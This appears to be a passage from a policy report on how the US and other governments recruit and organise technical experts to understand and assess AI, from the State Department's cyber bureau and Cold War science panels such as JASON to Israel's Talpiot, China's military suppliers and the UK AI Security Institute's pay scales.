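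The bureau was small. It had about $24 million and 108 positions in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to *Cyber Diplomacy*, Love-Grayer's April 2025 testimony for GAO. Fick told GAO he expected to have trouble competing with private employers for people with the right skills. Officials said the bureau's work on internet governance overlapped with the special envoy's work on AI, so the government's few technology diplomats spent some of their time working out who was responsible for what.

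The department tried to spread cyber knowledge beyond the bureau. It set up a course at the Foreign Service Institute, where diplomats train, and aimed to have a trained cyber and digital officer in every embassy by the end of 2024. It also began to consider knowledge of cyber issues when choosing ambassadors. In April 2023 the Foreign Service introduced a skill code for staff who work on cyber, digital and emerging technology, according to Federal News Network's *State Dept cyber bureau plans to add tech experts to every embassy*. The code serves the same purpose as the Pentagon's unfinished codes for AI workers.

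By March 2025 the bureau had trained more than 250 officers, enough for at least one in each of the roughly 170 US embassies if they were spread evenly. With three-year postings, the department would have to train about 57 new officers a year to keep one in each embassy. Love-Grayer's total doesn't show how many of the 250 still worked on digital issues. Fick promised only "some basic training", which might be enough to recognize an important development and report it to Washington. An officer would need far more training to judge whether a foreign company's AI claims were true.

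Congress also authorized regional technology officers in December 2022. Each would cover several countries from one embassy, which makes better use of scarce expertise than placing a beginner in each country. It is unclear how many the department has posted.

### The 2025 reorganization

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganization that moved the digital bureau under the official responsible for economic growth, according to Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025). A court blocked the planned layoffs until the Supreme Court allowed them in July. On July 11 the department dismissed 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service members, all of whom worked in the United States, according to TRT World's *Will the State Department's loss of seasoned diplomats diminish America's global sway?* Cybersecurity Dive, citing three people familiar with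 the matter, reported that between nine and 11 of them came from the digital bureau. They held 8 to 10 percent of the bureau's 108 positions, but they included five of the eight members of the team that handled relations with individual countries and regions, among them its director.

The department also divided up what remained.

| Part of the bureau | Its work | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
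| International Cyberspace Security | Joint responses to cyberattacks, rules for state behavior online | Moved to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| International Information and Communications Policy | Internet governance, technical standards, the digital economy | Stayed in the bureau |
| Digital Freedom | Human rights online | Effectively closed, with many staff moved to public diplomacy |
| Strategy, Programs and Communications | Planning, publicity and cyber aid to other countries | Aid staff stayed; the rest moved to the economic under secretary's staff |

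The special envoy's small office lost all five of its civil servants, though some Foreign Service officers stayed. Seth Center, then the acting special envoy, had helped lead the American delegation to the first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024.

The department probably lost more technical expertise than one would expect from the number of dismissals, because 82 percent of those dismissed were civil servants. Civil servants usually stay in Washington in the same field for years, while Foreign Service officers rotate, so civil servants are the ones who remember why an agreement is worded as it is and which engineer at another agency to call. Rubio said the department was eliminating positions, not targeting people. If so, technical knowledge did not protect employees whose offices the department closed.

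Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was "short-sighted and illogical" to separate the security staff from the digital policy staff, because the issues depend on each other. The State Department replied that many of the offices it planned to close were outdated or duplicated work. Most of the critics were former cyber diplomats or anonymous insiders, who had reasons to defend the bureau. But the bureau's work did overlap with that of the special envoy's office, as GAO had reported before the reorganization. Merging the two offices would have addressed the overlap, but the department instead spread the same subjects over more offices.

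The Bureau of Emerging Threats formally opened in March 2026 with five offices, for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space and threat assessment. Its subjects include the misuse of AI by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. It reports to the under secretary for arms control. That reporting line could help if governments start to negotiate limits on AI, because arms control officials have decades of experience with verification.

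The State Department did not disclose the budget or staffing of its new Bureau of Emerging Threats, according to Computer Weekly, so the bureau's technical knowledge is hard to judge. Its three leaders came from regional and public diplomacy posts, according to JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. Anny Vu, who heads the bureau, had recently run the US embassy in Beijing and knows China, one of the bureau's main subjects, very well, but she will still need staff who can explain what a Chinese AI model can do.

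The inspector general found that the State Department was spending $3.2 million every two weeks on employees who had received layoff notices in 2025 and were on administrative leave, according to *Cut first, measure later* (Newhouse, 2026). At that rate, the department would spend the equivalent of the digital bureau's old annual budget in 15 weeks. In October 2026 it began a pilot program to hire mid-career staff. *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the employees it had laid off had found little success in the hiring process. Mid-career hiring is a promising way to recruit engineers, who rarely want to start at the bottom of the diplomatic service, but it is unclear how many technical people the program will take.

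Ordinary diplomats are meanwhile learning to use AI. The department has trained about 55,000 people in generative AI over two years and has its own chatbot, StateChat, according to *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a Nextgov/FCW page sponsored by a technology company. Drafting cables with a chatbot is useful and may help diplomats ask better questions, but it does not prepare them to negotiate over AI chips.

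### Technology ambassadors in Denmark and France

In 2017 Denmark appointed Casper Klynge, a career diplomat who had been ambassador to Indonesia, as the first technology ambassador, on the theory that a few technology companies had become as important to Denmark as many countries. He worked mainly from Silicon Valley, with staff in Copenhagen and Beijing. His main task was to represent Danish interests to the companies and report what he learned.

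Klynge's job was harder than an ordinary ambassador's, because companies have no obligation to receive an ambassador. The New York Times reported in 2019 that he had trouble getting meetings with top executives at the largest companies. In 2020 he left for a job at Microsoft, which shows how easily knowledge gained in such a post can go to the companies it is supposed to watch. Denmark kept the post and used it to build alliances, working with the State Department on the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy. Governments, companies and civil society groups from more than 100 countries signed the pledge. It commits them to general principles, so it required little engineering expertise.

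In 2018 France appointed a technologist, Henri Verdier, as its ambassador for digital affairs. He had co-founded a data company and run the government's central digital office, so he could discuss software directly with engineers and knew what a state can realistically build. A career diplomat like Denmark's Casper Klynge starts with better knowledge of how governments negotiate. The two appointments don't clearly show which background works better, because the ambassadors had different tasks and nobody has measured the results.

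One ambassador can alert a ministry to a new technology, but the ministry still needs people at home who can act on the warning. A small country's foreign ministry could share this work with the science ministry or regulators, as the State Department does when it borrows experts from other agencies. American diplomats negotiating the UN cybercrime treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, worked with specialists in technology, cybercrime policy and law enforcement from those agencies.

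### The Dutch negotiation over chip machines

A negotiation over chip-making machines shows how much can depend on a single technical number. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. The Netherlands had already stopped ASML from selling its most advanced type to China. The United States also wanted to restrict some machines of the older type, known as immersion machines, and reached an unpublished agreement with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023.

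In March the Dutch minister for foreign trade, whose post was part of the foreign ministry, told parliament that exports of the "most advanced" immersion machines would need a license, but she did not define the phrase. ASML, which makes the machines, said that it had not received an exact definition either and took the phrase to mean its NXT:2000i and later models. The company's interpretation was the best public guide to the restriction for several months.

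The rule that followed in June 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometers or less. Overlay is how precisely a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the layer below. A factory can print finer circuits than its machine normally allows by exposing the same layer several times, but alignment errors can ruin the result. The limit covered the NXT:2000i but did not cover two slightly older models, the 1970i and 1980i.

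American officials thought those models could also help Chinese factories make advanced chips. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to machines with an overlay error of up to 2.40 nanometers if they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government resented Washington deciding on exports from the Netherlands, and in September 2024 it took over the licensing of both models. ASML had meanwhile sold many machines to China, which accounted for 46 percent of its system sales in the third quarter of 2023. Many of those orders predated the rule, and some were for machines that nobody wanted to restrict.

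Technical staff made the restriction enforceable, since a customs officer can check a model against an overlay figure but can't decide what "most advanced" means. The gap between 1.50 and 2.40 may have been a mistake by people who underestimated the older machines, or a deliberate compromise to protect ASML's sales. The public record doesn't show who proposed the number. Either way, the negotiators needed an engineer from outside ASML to tell them which machines each limit would let through and what a factory could do with them.

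## Outside scientific advisers since the Cold War

Governments that need technical advice from someone with no stake in the outcome, as the chip negotiators did, have often brought in scientists for a few weeks or months. In the 1950s most leading American physicists worked at universities and few wanted a government career, but many had held clearances since their wartime weapons work. They could study a secret problem, give their advice and go back to their laboratories.

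### The Killian panel and the U-2

In 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower feared a surprise nuclear attack. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb years before the CIA expected it, and American intelligence knew little about Soviet bombers and missiles. Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study how science could reduce the danger. Killian recruited about 40 scientists and engineers, who split into groups on offensive weapons, air defense and intelligence. Eisenhower's backing gave them access to secret programs, and they reported in February 1955.

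Edwin Land, the inventor who ran the camera company Polaroid, led the six-person intelligence group. Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach describe its work in a CIA history of the U-2 spy plane. Lockheed had designed a light aircraft that could photograph the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet. The Air Force rejected the design in June 1954, partly because the plane had only one engine and partly because the Air Force had already chosen other aircraft. Land's group included James Baker, a Harvard lens designer who could judge what a camera could capture from that height, and it decided the plane was worth building.

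In November, Land and Killian took the idea directly to Eisenhower, who approved it within weeks and put the CIA in charge. The U-2 first flew in August 1955. Flights over the Soviet Union began in July 1956 and soon indicated that it had far fewer long-range bombers than the US Air Force feared.

The panel spotted a good aircraft design that the responsible service had turned down, and it had access to someone who could overrule that service. It didn't invent the aircraft, and it had allies inside the government. The Air Force was also developing other reconnaissance planes, so the United States would probably have obtained similar photographs eventually without the panel.

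The Killian panel's influence on missiles is harder to isolate because a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann had already persuaded the Air Force to speed up work on an intercontinental missile. The panel urged Eisenhower to make that missile a top national priority, which he did in September 1955. It also recommended a shorter-range missile that ships could launch, and this advice contributed to the Navy's Polaris program. The National Security Council had departments respond to the panel's recommendations, so officials couldn't simply ignore them.

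### The President's Science Advisory Committee

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower made Killian his science adviser and moved an existing advisory group into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee had fewer than 20 members at a time. The president appointed them, usually on the advice of the science adviser and the sitting members. Most were university scientists who met for about two days a month. They answered the president's questions, raised their own and had the clearances to examine weapons programs. From 1962 the science adviser also ran an Office of Science and Technology, whose permanent staff could follow up between meetings.

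This arrangement broke down under President Richard Nixon. In March 1969 he proposed Safeguard, a system of missiles meant to shoot down incoming warheads. George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, who had advised Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy on science, publicly opposed it. Critics argued that an attacker could overwhelm the system or blind its radars for much less than the system would cost to build.

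Richard Garwin, a physicist who served on the President's Science Advisory Committee, led a White House panel that advised against further subsidies for a supersonic airliner. The Nixon administration kept the panel's 1969 report secret, and Garwin testified against the airliner in Congress the following year. Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The administration released the report only that August, after a lawsuit.

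Nixon's aides considered such opposition disloyal. After his reelection Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members and did not replace them. He abolished the Office of Science and Technology in 1973, officially to shrink the White House staff.

A president will stop asking for confidential advice if his advisers then campaign against him. But the White House was hiding an expert study of the proposed American supersonic airliner while Congress decided whether to pay for the plane. The critics' technical judgment also held up fairly well. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, never found customers beyond the two countries' own airlines, and in 1975 Congress voted to close the only site of the Safeguard missile-defense system, soon after it opened. The dispute was one of several causes of the end of the President's Science Advisory Committee. Many academics' opposition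 to the Vietnam War soured relations with the White House, and the president depended less on the committee because the Pentagon had had its own research chief and technical staff since 1958.

### The Defense Science Board and JASON

The Pentagon created the Defense Science Board in 1956 and chose its members, many of whom came from the defense industry. JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists that began in 1960 and has always chosen its own. (The name comes from the Greek myth and is not an acronym.)

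| Body | Who chose the members | Who set the questions | What members could see | Who read the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killian panel | Killian, with the president's backing | Eisenhower, in broad terms | Secret military and intelligence programs | Eisenhower and the National Security Council |
| President's Science Advisory Committee | The president, usually on scientists' advice | The president, his adviser and the members | Secret military programs | The president |
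| Defense Science Board | The Defense Department | Senior defense officials | Classified material for each study | Senior defense officials |
| JASON | Its own leaders | Agencies, in negotiation with the group | Classified material for each study | The agency that paid |

*JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) described JASON as a group of 30 to 40 members, all with top secret clearances, who met for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. Five to 10 agencies paid for its studies. JASON accepted only specific questions that it could answer with technical arguments, and it did not advise on policy. Members could serve for decades, so they often knew a program's history better than the officials running it.

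JASON members occasionally chose their own subjects. In 1967, some who were alarmed by talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam wrote a secret study rejecting the idea, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the government watchdog group POGO.

JASON risked its funding to keep control of its membership. In the early 2000s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) told the group to admit three people. JASON refused, saying they did not meet its standards. DARPA, which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and managed the contract that other agencies used, cut the group off. A more senior Pentagon office then took over the contract.

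The Pentagon ended a program to put an electric rail gun on Army tanks after JASON found that nobody could make the gun small enough. In 1995 a JASON study concluded that the United States could judge its nuclear weapons to be reliable without test explosions, which allowed President Bill Clinton to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. Both findings influenced decisions because each answered a technical question that an official already had to settle.

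Such cases may be exceptional, because JASON does not formally track what happens to its advice and most of its reports are secret. *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (Defense News, 2019) quotes a former intelligence official who said they had come across one JASON study in more than a decade, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality."

### How JASON lost its Pentagon contract

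By 2019 a single Pentagon contract with the nonprofit MITRE paid for running the JASON advisory panel. Aftergood (2019) explained in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* that any agency could add an order for its own study. The Pentagon's research and engineering office was choosing a company for the next five-year contract when it canceled the competition on March 28, days before the old contract expired. It offered to pay for one study instead. A spokeswoman told Defense News that the office now needed only one study and that the change made "the most economic sense."

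JASON had worked for many agencies, which kept it from depending on one customer's opinion. But the agencies all ordered studies through the same contract, so one office's decision threatened work for the CIA, the Census Bureau and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons.

The nuclear agency kept the group from closing with a contract that ran until January 2020, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). In December 2019 Congress directed the defense secretary to seek the group's advice "on an ongoing basis" in a section of the annual defense bill titled *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group*. The bill also required the Pentagon to give Congress 180 days' notice before ending the contract, according to the American Institute of Physics.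 The next month the nuclear agency extended its own $5 million contract for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*.

The Pentagon still requested no money for JASON in fiscal year 2021, so the House added $3 million for its overhead, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even if Congress forced the department to keep a contract with JASON, it could not make officials ask good questions or use the answers.

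JASON still works through MITRE. In March 2026 it finished a study that Congress had ordered on the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) concludes that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the problems seen so far do not call the weapons' present performance into question. The finding was awkward for the nuclear agency, which wants to spend tens of billions of dollars to produce new cores. In July the agency released JASON's unclassified summary with the text blacked out. It released the full summary on August 7 but has withheld the report itself, according to Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*.

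The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) presents the study as support for the group's campaign against the new cores. JASON's advice was more mixed, since it also recommended building the capacity to produce cores in case aging causes problems later. Readers could check this only because the summary became public.

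### Would this work for AI?

These advisers were most useful when they had access to all the relevant information, did not depend on anyone with a stake in the answer, advised someone who could act on their findings, and could hand the work to capable staff. The evidence for these conditions comes from a handful of well-known cases, and successful advice is more likely to become well known. The conditions are still a reasonable test of whether the old methods could help with frontier AI.

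Full access would be harder to arrange for a similar panel on AI. In 1954 the government owned or had paid for most of the secrets that the Killian panel needed, so a presidential order was enough. An AI panel would also need unreleased models, training records and failed test runs that belong to companies. The president's Super Intelligence Force is planning ways for developers to notify the government of breaches and jailbreaks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. A panel could learn from these notices what had gone wrong, but they would not let it run its own tests.

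Access also depends on the government's goodwill. Weeks before Eisenhower commissioned the Killian study, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. His opposition to a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb had counted against him.

The hardest condition to meet is probably that advisers' income not depend on what they judge. The Killian panel's members included businessmen, but Land's company had no stake in which aircraft the government bought. Today many leading experts hold shares in the companies whose models a panel would judge. They would also give up a lot of income by leaving for a summer. In 2004 JASON paid $850 a day, or about $25,500 for six weeks of work, and members accepted it although industry would have paid 10 times as much. In 2025 OpenAI's average stock compensation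 was about $173,000 per employee for every six weeks.

University researchers have fewer conflicts of interest, although some consult for AI companies or rely on their grants. But they rarely train models on the scale that frontier companies do. A panel could combine academics with former company employees who have sold their shares, and ask current employees to testify without letting them write the conclusions.

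Powerful officials who will read outside advice are easier to find now because senior officials pay close attention to AI. The president's science advisers had Nixon's attention but lost it. Officials tend to listen before they have committed themselves to a decision. Eisenhower had not yet chosen a spy plane when Land came to see him, but Nixon had already proposed Safeguard when scientists attacked it. An AI panel would be more useful before a department signs a large contract or announces a policy.

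Staff who can act on outside advice need not all be scientists. Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 program for the CIA, was an economist, but he had Lockheed's engineers and Air Force officers to work with. AI agencies have less support of this kind. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing center has $10 million a year and no permanent leader. If a panel recommended testing every new frontier model for a particular weakness, that center would have to do much of the work.

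AI changes quickly, which creates a problem that Cold War advisers rarely faced. Congress ordered the plutonium study in March 2024, and JASON finished it two years later. Plutonium changes little in that time, but a study of one frontier model would be obsolete long before it was finished.

In a January 2017 report on AI for the Pentagon, JASON warned that neural networks, the technology behind today's models, were difficult to verify and explain, which is still true. Its view of general-purpose AI has held up less well. It treated the field as a small research area with little near-term relevance to defense, and said most computer scientists thought claims of an existential threat from AI were uninformed. Five months later, Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. JASON was not unusual in failing to foresee what followed, since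 few people inside or outside the companies did.

An agency would therefore get more from outside scientists by asking them how to design a reliable evaluation, or check compliance with an AI agreement, than by asking how good a particular model is. Its own testers could then apply the method to each new release.

### The Pentagon's boards after 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of many Pentagon advisory boards in April 2025, including the Defense Science Board. His predecessor, Lloyd Austin, had also cleared out the boards when he took office in 2021. A new administration is entitled to choose its advisers, but each mass dismissal removes people who know a program's history. JASON preserves that knowledge by keeping members for decades.

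In early 2026 the Pentagon merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board, which had brought in business leaders. Emil Michael, its technology chief, established the new Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The new board is supposed to deliver advice faster, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Form New Innovation Board*. Its first chair, Milan Nikolich, works at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and previously held a senior Pentagon research post, according to Edwards (2026), in *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board*.

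By June the board had 33 members, all approved by Hegseth. Two of them, Steven Walker and Victoria Coleman, are former DARPA directors, so the board has technical experience. *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the board's first tasks were a missile test range in the Pacific and faster software delivery. Software delivery bears on AI, but neither task involves assessing frontier models.

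Other boards advise on policy or on a single service. Hegseth named 15 members to the Defense Policy Board in July, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to sUAS News' *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (2026). Smith's *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (2026) reports that the Air Force appointed 14 people to its Scientific Advisory Board the same month. In September Hegseth created a board on homeland defense and made himself its chair, according to Seck's *Hegseth to chair Pentagon's new Homeland Defense advisory board* (2026). As chair he will hear the board's advice, but members may hesitate to tell him that he is wrong.

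### The president's council and AI risk

The White House again has a science advisory committee, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Its co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Trump named its first 13 members in March 2026, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Διορισμός δεκατριών στελεχών τεχνολογίας στο συμβούλιο συμβούλων του Τραμπ* (2026).

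In October the Super Intelligence Force decided to commission the council to write a report on AI risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability," according to NDTV. The task force must also write its own report within 120 days, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. The council's advice could therefore reach officials while they are still deciding what to recommend.

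The council has a powerful reader but falls well short on independence. Its first 13 members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, according to The Insider's *Трамп назначил своих советников по ИИ, среди них Цукерберг, Брин и Хуанг*, a Russian report. More than half come from companies that sell AI models, chips or computing power. Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, is also a member. John Martinis, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, is the clearest exception to the dominance of business leaders. Sacks also takes part in the task force that commissioned the report, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

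The council members from competing companies know what their companies' systems can do and could supply information that a panel of professors would struggle to get. But they would all benefit from a report that favored voluntary measures over regulation, so their rivalry would do little to prevent bias on that question. The council can have up to 24 members, which leaves the White House room to appoint scientists with no financial interest in whether the industry is regulated.

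## How Israel, China and the United Kingdom staff for technical expertise

The United States depends on people who choose to work for the government, including engineers on two-year appointments and professors who advise for a summer. Israel drafts many of its future engineers at 18 and can call them back from jobs at technology companies. China trains engineers in state institutions and also buys AI from hundreds of outside suppliers. The United Kingdom also relies on people who choose government work, but it has gathered more than 100 technical staff in one civilian institute, where some earn about twice their base civil service salary.

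| | Israel | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| How technical people enter | Conscription, with early selection for technical units | Military and defense universities, state laboratories, contracts with companies | Open applications, including from abroad |
| Pay | Low for conscripts, higher for those who sign on | State pay for officers; companies pay their own staff | Up to £145,000 at the AI Security Institute |
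| How long they stay | About nine years in the elite Talpiot program, then reserve duty | Often a career for officers; the length of a contract for companies | No compulsory service |
| Who assesses frontier AI | Unclear | Regulators check public chatbots; the military's testers are unknown | The AI Security Institute |

### How Israel selects its engineers

Military service is compulsory for most Jewish Israelis, so the army can test a large share of each year's 18-year-olds before a university or company recruits them. Its most selective technical program is Talpiot, which prepares scientists and engineers to develop military technology. Two Hebrew University professors proposed it in 1974, a few months after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel, and it opened in 1979.

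The first class of Israel's Talpiot program was meant for 25 people out of as many as 10,000 test takers, according to Palladium's *The U.S. Can Learn From Israel's Cognitive Meritocracy*. The founders wanted people in the top 5 percent for intelligence who also had "stable and pleasant personalities". The program now takes 50 recruits a year, who train for three years and then serve six more in the armed forces or the Ministry of Defense, according to the ministry's *Nurturing Future Generations*. Recruits earn a degree in physics and mathematics, and high salaries for five of their six years of service, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IDF to recruit olim for hi-tech course*.

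Someone who joins Talpiot at 18 therefore cannot leave until about 27. With 50 recruits a year, only about 300 graduates are serving their six years at any time, which is enough to supply research leaders but not to staff a whole army. The ministry also reports that about a tenth of the 850 people who had graduated by 2013 had won prestigious security awards. This is weak evidence that the training works, because people chosen so carefully might have done well anywhere.

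Israel's Unit 8200 intercepts communications, much as the National Security Agency does, and press estimates usually put it at several thousand soldiers. It selects most of them when they are conscripted, using school records and tests, but the share of candidates it accepts is unclear.

The army also recruits through universities. One program for graduates requires a degree average of at least 75, interviews with technological units, a security check and 24 months of permanent service, according to the IDF, Israel's armed forces. The Technion, a technical university in Haifa, offers a four-semester master's program with free tuition and a monthly stipend. The program's graduates serve 32 compulsory months and three more years as career officers, and do research on military data.

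### Reservists from technology companies

Israel's Unit 8200 lacked the expertise to build a large language model. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former intelligence official, said in a public talk that "we had no clue how to train a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model). The unit unsuccessfully asked OpenAI to run ChatGPT on the military's secure systems, according to a 2025 Guardian investigation excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

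After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Israel called up hundreds of thousands of reservists, including officers who had built language models in the private sector, some at Google, Meta and Microsoft. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, sought out people with this experience, who helped it develop a model trained on intercepted Palestinian communications. Google said that its employees' reserve duty was "not connected" to the company.

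Israel thus got experienced builders within months without having to match their salaries. Former members of the unit had already worked with secrets, which probably shortened their vetting. The US Army's Detachment 201 gets far less time from its technology executives.

The same expertise made surveillance easier. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that AI let them track human rights activists and monitor Palestinian construction in the West Bank. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army declined to describe its methods because the information is sensitive. It is therefore unclear how often the new model makes mistakes or who checks it.

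Israel has its own engineers but also depends on American companies. Its use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose sharply after the attack, according to an Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025). The army told the AP that AI tools help it find targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that analysts examine each target with senior officers. The army has released no test results that would let outsiders check these claims.

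### The warning failure of October 2023

Unit 8200 failed to warn of the attack in which Hamas killed about 1,200 people. Its commander, Brigadier General Yossi Sariel, resigned in September 2024. Ynet's *Unit 8200* reports that he admitted the unit had ignored vital field intelligence, and blamed a "false conception". The Guardian had reported that April that Sariel had written a 2021 book on combining human and artificial intelligence.

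The New York Times reported in 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year in advance. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed her warning as imaginary. Israeli leaders generally believed that Hamas did not want a war.

As with Iraq's aluminum tubes, someone in government had the relevant knowledge, but a fixed assumption prevailed. Some critics of Sariel go further and argue that Unit 8200's fascination with technology led it to neglect older intelligence methods. That is plausible but hard to prove, since we can't know how a less technical unit would have done in 2023. The analyst's warning also came from inside the unit, so at least some of its specialists weren't distracted.

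The failure is a poor argument against hiring engineers, because they were never the people best placed to judge what Hamas wanted. But a government that hires AI experts still has to give them a way to challenge a senior officer. Otherwise, a colonel could dismiss even an excellent evaluation of a Chinese model without giving a reason.

### China's universities, laboratories and suppliers

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of getting the People's Liberation Army (PLA), state defense companies, universities and private firms to share technology and people. The National University of Defense Technology trains many of the PLA's technical officers. Seven civilian universities with close military ties, often called the Seven Sons of National Defense, supply engineers to state defense companies. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in 2020 that these seven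 supplied about three quarters of the graduates those companies recruited from 29 leading universities.

The best public evidence on the private suppliers comes from purchasing records. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analyzed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. According to Army Recognition's summary of the results, the notices named 1,560 winning organizations, of which 338 won more than once. The other 1,222, or 78 percent, won a single contract. "Nontraditional vendors", a category separate from state-owned companies and research institutions, won 764 contracts, or about 27 percent of the total if each notice covers one contract.

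The PLA is therefore trying many suppliers. The Decoder describes a related study that found the PLA has asked for AI to track ships, find targets, defend networks, control drone swarms and make deepfakes. These requests don't show whether the products worked or whether troops use them.

An earlier study, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020. The later total is about four times higher per year, but the two studies collected records differently, which may explain part of the increase. Both studies cover only records that China chooses to publish, so they miss secret projects, which probably include the most advanced ones. The records also don't show how many AI specialists the PLA employs or how well its buyers judge what companies offer.

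Purges may weaken those buyers, because an official who fears investigation may choose a safe supplier over a better one. Li Shangfu ran the PLA's equipment purchasing department before he became defense minister, and the Communist Party expelled him for corruption in 2024 as part of a wider purge. But military purchase notices that mention DeepSeek multiplied in 2025, so the purge has not stopped the PLA from buying new AI.

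### What Chinese military writers admit

Since about 2015, Chinese military writers have openly used the phrase "five incapables" to criticize PLA officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, collected this and similar criticisms in a 2019 article. The phrase describes commanders, so it isn't direct evidence of how many engineers the PLA has. But an officer who struggles to judge a situation will also struggle to notice when an AI system has misjudged it.

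Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI for a 2024 study. The Chinese experts he read thought that several technical obstacles, including poor data and inadequate testing, could keep the PLA from using AI well. Similar complaints are common at the Pentagon.

Such writing may exaggerate or hide weaknesses. An author who wants money for a training program has a reason to exaggerate a shortage, and slogans like the "five incapables" serve the party's campaigns to make officers train harder. Censors may remove criticism of particular units or leaders. American researchers also choose which articles to translate. The sources support the claim that Chinese experts see real weaknesses, but can't establish whether China's expertise gap is larger than America's.

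It is also unclear who tests frontier models for the PLA. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and political content is a major concern. In 2025, existing laboratories and universities formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American institutes. Neither body is known to advise the military. But the government could probably examine any Chinese company's model, which the British government cannot do with an American one.

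### How Britain pays and hires its testers

The United Kingdom does not control a leading frontier AI developer, since Google owns London-based DeepMind. The government created the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, four months after it started building the team, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry.

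The institute pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance". The AI Security Institute's September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, says the job falls outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff because it requires deep knowledge of frontier AI. The dollar amounts below use an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound.

| Level | Base salary | Total salary | Total in dollars |
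|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £65,000–£75,000 | $87,000–$100,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £85,000–£95,000 | $113,000–$127,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £105,000–£115,000 | $140,000–$153,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £125,000–£135,000 | $167,000–$180,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £145,000 | $193,000 |

The allowance lets the institute pay a researcher more without promoting her to manage people. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, but level 7 has a larger allowance. The government also adds 28.97 percent of the base salary to her pension.

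The top salary is slightly below the US General Schedule ceiling of $197,200, so higher pay can't explain why the institute recruits people whom American agencies lose. Its other advantages probably matter more. Staff test models before release, publish their research and work with the companies' safety teams. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times profile reprinted by The Indian Express, reports that Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a red team at the institute, chose it over a job in San Francisco.

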